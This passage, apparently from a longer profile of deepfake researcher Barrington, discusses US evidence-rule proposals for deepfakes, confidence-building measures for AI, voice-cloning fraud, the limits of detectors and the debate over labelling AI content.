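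The Iowa Supreme Court was firmer in State v. Amyda. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes how a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, but police never found the device that recorded the video. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The court upheld its admission under Iowa's own authentication rule. Adding "may" to such a rule would not have helped the defendant, because there was no proof of forgery to weigh against her testimony.

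Scholars disagree about how much evidence rules need to change. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University considers the American rules mostly adequate because they already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including those made with AI. He sees the gap in how the rules handle non-expert witnesses who testify about what an AI system concluded. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University are less confident in the rules, which they argue assume that people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least know when their judgement is failing, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Barrington's results count against the assumption that people can tell the two apart, at least for voices.

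### What the rules committee did

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts amendments for the federal courts, could recommend adding "may". In November 2024 it agreed to work on two AI rules, one for deepfakes and one for the output of software, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024).

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in its May report that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted for now. It had found few examples of courts dealing with deepfakes, despite extensive commentary about them. In a Federal Judicial Center survey of district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, only fifteen respondents reported having handled a deepfake issue.

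Those numbers are good reason to doubt that courts face a flood of deepfake disputes, but weaker reason to think that forgeries are rare. Judges count a deepfake issue only when somebody raises one, so the survey would miss a clone good enough to convince both sides' witnesses.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules did draft a rule to hold in reserve, Rule 901(c), which differs from the Lawfare proposal. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. In a draft note, the committee explained that meeting one of the examples in Rule 901(b) would no longer be enough at that point, because a witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. This reasoning is close to that in the Lawfare article, but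 the draft rule would solve the problem with a stricter test.

| | Rule 901 now | With "may" added | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All evidence | All evidence | Items challenged as AI fabrications |
| What the party offering the item must show | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | The same | That it is more likely than not genuine, once the challenger has produced enough evidence of fabrication |
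| A witness recognises the voice, but there is strong proof of forgery | The judge arguably must admit it | The judge may exclude it | The judge must exclude it unless the party offering it meets the higher standard |

The draft protects better against baseless claims, because just calling a recording a deepfake would not trigger an inquiry. But challengers would often need a detector to make their case, and one as prone to false alarms as Barrington's early voice detector was on DeepSpeak could cast doubt on an authentic recording. The committee's other draft, Rule 707, would address part of this risk by requiring a party that offers an AI system's output at trial without an expert to show that the output is reliable. The committee revised that draft after mixed public comments but did not send it forward.

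In May the committee also decided to consult technical experts in the autumn on whether either rule was needed. It scheduled a symposium for October, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts, though few cases had been reported so far, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

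The warnings did not produce a rule. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Amending the federal evidence rules takes about three years, so even if officials changed course promptly, judges would have the present wording of Rule 901(b)(5) until about the end of the decade.

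## Policy work and public views on AI harms

Barrington's policy work began in January 2023, two years before the Lawfare article. According to her website, she was a student facilitator at a workshop that OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held that month on confidence-building measures for AI. Such measures, which include sharing information, lower the risk that misunderstandings between rivals will lead to armed conflict.

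### Confidence-building measures for AI

Confidence-building measures became popular in the Cold War. Rival states set up direct phone lines for nuclear crises, invited each other's observers to military exercises and exchanged data on troop movements. In the workshop's proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues apply the same thinking to foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They argue that such measures suit a fast-changing technology because most are voluntary and states can revise or drop them more easily than a treaty. The UN's disarmament research institute has also studied the idea, for example in Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

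The proceedings list six kinds of measure:

- Crisis hotlines let rival governments ask each other who or what was behind an action.
- Incident sharing collects reports of accidents and near misses, as aviation does.
- Model cards, system cards and transparency reports describe what a model is for, where it fails and how it did in tests.
- Content provenance and watermarks help people trace where a piece of content came from.
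- Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises bring rivals together to probe models for dangerous abilities and rehearse a crisis.
- Dataset and evaluation sharing helps AI companies check that their models refuse dangerous requests.

Content provenance is the closest to Barrington's research. In March 2022 a deepfake spread online in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Suppose that a similar fake showed a president ordering an attack on a neighbouring country, and that his government had already promised to sign its official videos. The measure would then work in three steps:

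1. Whenever the government publishes a genuine video, its software attaches a record of the video's origin and edits. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the file, so later tampering is detectable.
2. The neighbour checks the suspect video and finds no valid record.
3. It treats the video as unconfirmed and uses the hotline to ask about it before responding.

Shoker and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in these measures. Watermarks, which are hidden in the content, are easier to defeat than signed records. Ordinary JPEG compression destroys some image watermarks, and a forger can add a watermark to authentic content. Some governments also prefer technologies that are hard to trace back to them. Hotlines fail when one side refuses to answer, as the Chinese military did when the US defence secretary called during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023.

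The proceedings do not link any of these ideas to Barrington, so it is unclear which, if any, came from her. Sarah Shoker of OpenAI and Andrew Reddie of Berkeley are the lead authors, and Barrington is one of 21 others listed alphabetically. According to the credit note, all the authors contributed by sharing ideas at the workshop, writing or giving editorial feedback. Her later work on live avatars relates to a warning in the proceedings that people might soon hold conversations with interactive deepfakes.

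### Talks to officials and researchers

Later in 2023, Barrington led a session on AI and cybersecurity for TechWomen, a US State Department programme. Her overview covered topics ranging from deepfakes to how cyberattacks could contribute to nuclear war.

In January 2024, the month of the Biden robocall, Barrington and Farid joined a discussion of voice cloning at the White House. She wrote afterwards that automated detectors were accurate in the laboratory but "brittle" in reality, a word she borrowed from Patrick Traynor. She added that breaths and pauses were no longer enough to expose a clone, which was consistent with her own 2023 results on pauses. She saw no "silver bullet" and called for a mixture of collaboration, education, policymaking and technology, but did not propose a specific rule.

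By April, the federal government had banned robocalls that use AI-generated voices and was offering a cash prize for ways to limit voice-cloning fraud, according to NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024). There is no evidence that the White House discussion influenced either step.

On 17 July 2024 Barrington gave a technical keynote at the Alan Turing Institute's Women in AI Security Workshop on the methods Farid's group uses to tell real from AI-generated content. The accounts of these events are her own, and they show that she had access to officials and researchers but not what anyone did with her advice.

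### Old harms, made easier

In her August 2026 interview with RWC Pulse, Barrington said people have altered content to support false stories for hundreds of years, but they used to need skill with scissors or Photoshop. Now, she said, anyone can type a few lines of text and get something realistic. In her view, the scale, speed and ease of faking have grown sharply in the last three to five years.

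She described four main categories of harm. Political disinformation can work even on people who only half believe it, because it leaves them unsure what is true. Fraud ranges from huge thefts to fake advertisements in which Taylor Swift appears to promote Le Creuset cookware. Wartime propaganda includes viral footage of an attack in Tehran that later turns out to be fake. The last is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. She called it "a disaster before AI" and said AI has "enabled us to supercharge an existing harm".

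Her main example of fraud is a case in Hong Kong, where a finance worker at a multinational firm transferred $25 million after a video conference with deepfakes. In her interview with GetReal, she listed the same theft among the harms of fake audio, which is consistent because a convincing video call needs a voice as well as a face. The case is also relevant to her claim that AI mostly worsens old harms. Impersonating someone to steal money is an old crime, but until recently a thief could not easily imitate a particular person's face and voice in a live meeting.

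Barrington described the liar's dividend as a side effect of disinformation, in which people question everything so much that they no longer believe anything is real or fake. The term usually refers more narrowly to people exploiting such doubt. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in *Deep Fakes*, an article in the California Law Review.

Concern about the liar's dividend predates the term. In 1990 Newsweek warned that electronic photography would let Chinese officials dismiss authentic photographs of atrocities as fakes, according to a paper published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. General distrust and the liar's dividend call for different responses. Evidence about a specific recording can answer a politician who denies it, but will do little for somebody who has stopped trusting all recordings.

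### Yes-or-no detectors

Barrington told NPR in 2024 that if a deepfake detector labels a real political recording as fake, "we lose trust in everything". If it labels a fake as real, a forger can make anyone appear to say anything. She called it "hugely misleading" to offer people a browser plug-in that only answers yes or no to whether a recording is fake.

NPR tested three commercial voice detectors on 84 short clips, about half of them real recordings of reporters and the rest clones of the same reporters' voices. Pindrop Security's tool got three wrong and AI or Not's got about half wrong. The third, AI Voice Detector, got 20 wrong when it counted any clip with a score of at least 60% as AI-generated. The company then changed its scale so that scores between 20% and 80% counted as inconclusive. This cut the errors to five but left 32 clips without an answer, so the number of correct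 answers fell from 64 to 47.

The test was small and informal, and it only partly supports Barrington's complaint. Pindrop's result shows that a detector can do well on clips like these. But AI Voice Detector's errors depended heavily on the cutoff the company chose, and a user who saw only "yes" or "no" would not know that.

By 2026 she was calling detection "kind of an arms race". She told RWC Pulse that her group tries to build methods that will last, but accepts that better AI models will eventually make them obsolete. Detectors' accuracy dropped on DeepSpeak, which supports her view.

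### Why she would not label everything

Barrington does not want every piece of AI content labelled as fake. She told GetReal that technical methods "cannot, and should not, try to detect every case", and gave digital art and games as examples where a label does not help. She expects AI content to fill the internet and finds much of it creative and beautiful. She would rather help people ask whether something is real, or whether a human made it, and recognise when the question matters.

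Whether a deepfake is harmful depends in large part on consent. In 2024 the singer FKA twigs told a US Senate subcommittee that she had trained a deepfake of herself to handle her social media. Around the same time, OpenAI withdrew a voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after the actress objected. Barrington told Ford (2024), for a Vox newsletter, that the difference between the two cases was "the idea of consent". An "AI-generated" label would be accurate for both voices but would not show which woman had agreed.

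Barrington was enthusiastic about AI content but still pessimistic about deepfakes, estimating that their uses were about 95% bad and 5% good. These views are consistent because deepfakes, unlike much AI art, imitate real people.

The EU's AI Act has made labelling a practical dispute. After Anthropic explained how it watermarks text from its Claude models, Mike Masnick argued on the technology blog Techdirt in August 2026 that the burden would fall mostly on people who use such tools properly. His objection overlaps with Barrington's, because a watermark on all AI text would mark harmless writing as well as scams. But he also thinks the Act targets a threat that "never really materialized", which is hard to reconcile with her list of harms.

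Barrington has acknowledged the main limit of verifying what is real, telling Ford that "you can never truly prove something is real." A signed record can show that a file came from a certain camera or publisher and hasn't been changed since, but not that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. Most authentic recordings have no such record, so its absence proves little. Verification is therefore most useful for material whose makers plan ahead, such as news footage and official statements, and least useful for an old voicemail or a bystander's video.

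More than 100 technologists, journalists, lawyers and archivists also discussed cryptography and provenance as alternatives to the detection arms race at a Stanford conference in October 2024, according to Starling Lab's *Building Trust in the Age of AI* (2024).

### Companies, policymakers and powerful models

Barrington told RWC Pulse that there are ways to protect the public from misleading AI content. She said they are held back because technology companies have seemed "somewhat hesitant" to spend time and money on safety measures, and because policymakers are confused by a technology that is new and difficult to regulate.

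By April 2024 YouTube had announced that creators would have to label some AI-generated videos, and ElevenLabs offered a public detector for its own voices. Shoker and colleagues suggested that developers may hesitate to use watermarks because small developers may be unable to afford them and because developers may fear putting off customers.

The proceedings also describe a knowledge gap between technologists and policymakers, which fits Barrington's second criticism. But confusion does not explain every delay, since the federal rules committee understood the problem well enough to draft a deepfake rule before it decided to wait.

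In a 2026 episode of Pondering AI, Barrington and the host, Kimberly Nevala, discussed wider problems, including AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and access to powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos. They also discussed arguments against regulation and the comparison between AI and nuclear technology.

The nuclear analogy had come up at the 2023 workshop, where two groups independently proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Shoker and colleagues called the comparison potentially problematic. One difficulty is that software, unlike a nuclear site, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Governments trying to control AI have therefore focused on computer chips, but Shoker and colleagues warned that this is unlikely to prevent misuse, partly because open models are widely available.

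### Testing her advice

Barrington advises the public to step back from the content and ask who is posting it, why and how. She told RWC Pulse that this takes five seconds and can protect people from most disinformation and fraud.

The advice is sound for social media. Her listening study showed that people cannot rely on their ears, and checking the source remains useful however realistic fakes become. Ford noted that it would be easy to confirm that a clip came from FKA twigs's verified account, even though almost anyone could make an unauthorised copy of her. But five seconds may not be enough for a video that has spread widely, because a friend who was also fooled may have shared it, and finding the original poster takes longer.

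The same questions work badly on an urgent phone call because the scammer supplies the answers, using a cloned voice to indicate who is calling and an invented emergency to explain why. The call to Gary Schildhorn worked this way.

Knowing the voice may not help people spot a clone much either. Crosscut (2024) reported on an informal exercise in which an audience heard three clips of President Biden, two real and one cloned. Biden's voice is among the most familiar to Americans, but the audience's guesses at the clone were spread about evenly across the three clips, as if they had chosen at random.

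NPR offered better advice for calls. Families can agree in advance on questions that a scammer could not answer, and the Federal Trade Commission recommends calling back to make sure the number was not faked. Both checks rely on something the scammer does not control. A company could likewise confirm any large payment by calling a number it already has, which might have stopped the Hong Kong theft. Barrington asked in her GetReal interview how people could verify that a caller is really a member of their family.

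### How serious is the problem?

Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russia at the US National Security Council, has less confidence in technology. In *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he accepts that machine learning has made fakes easier to produce and harder to distinguish from genuine recordings, but he favours institutional safeguards over digital ones. In *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, he discussed the long history of faked media and what deepfakes did and did not do in the 2024 elections.

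Barrington also starts from history, but she puts more weight on how quickly faking has become easy. Their remedies are more alike. She advises people to check the source, which does not require a detector, and she and her co-authors proposed an institutional remedy, a change to the rules of evidence. That proposal also shows a weakness in relying on institutions, because a court that accepts a witness's recognition of a voice still depends on human hearing.

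Some harms from deepfakes are more serious than others. Even if deepfakes had little effect on the 2024 elections, that would be evidence only about political disinformation. The firm in Hong Kong still lost $25 million to deepfake fraud, and fake sexual images can hurt the people in them even when every viewer knows they are fake.

Farid's estimate of how much online content is fake, reported by CBS News, does not measure the damage that content causes, and Barrington's 95% figure was an off-the-cuff judgement in an interview. Records of money lost and people targeted, kept separately for each kind of harm, would be a better guide than either estimate.
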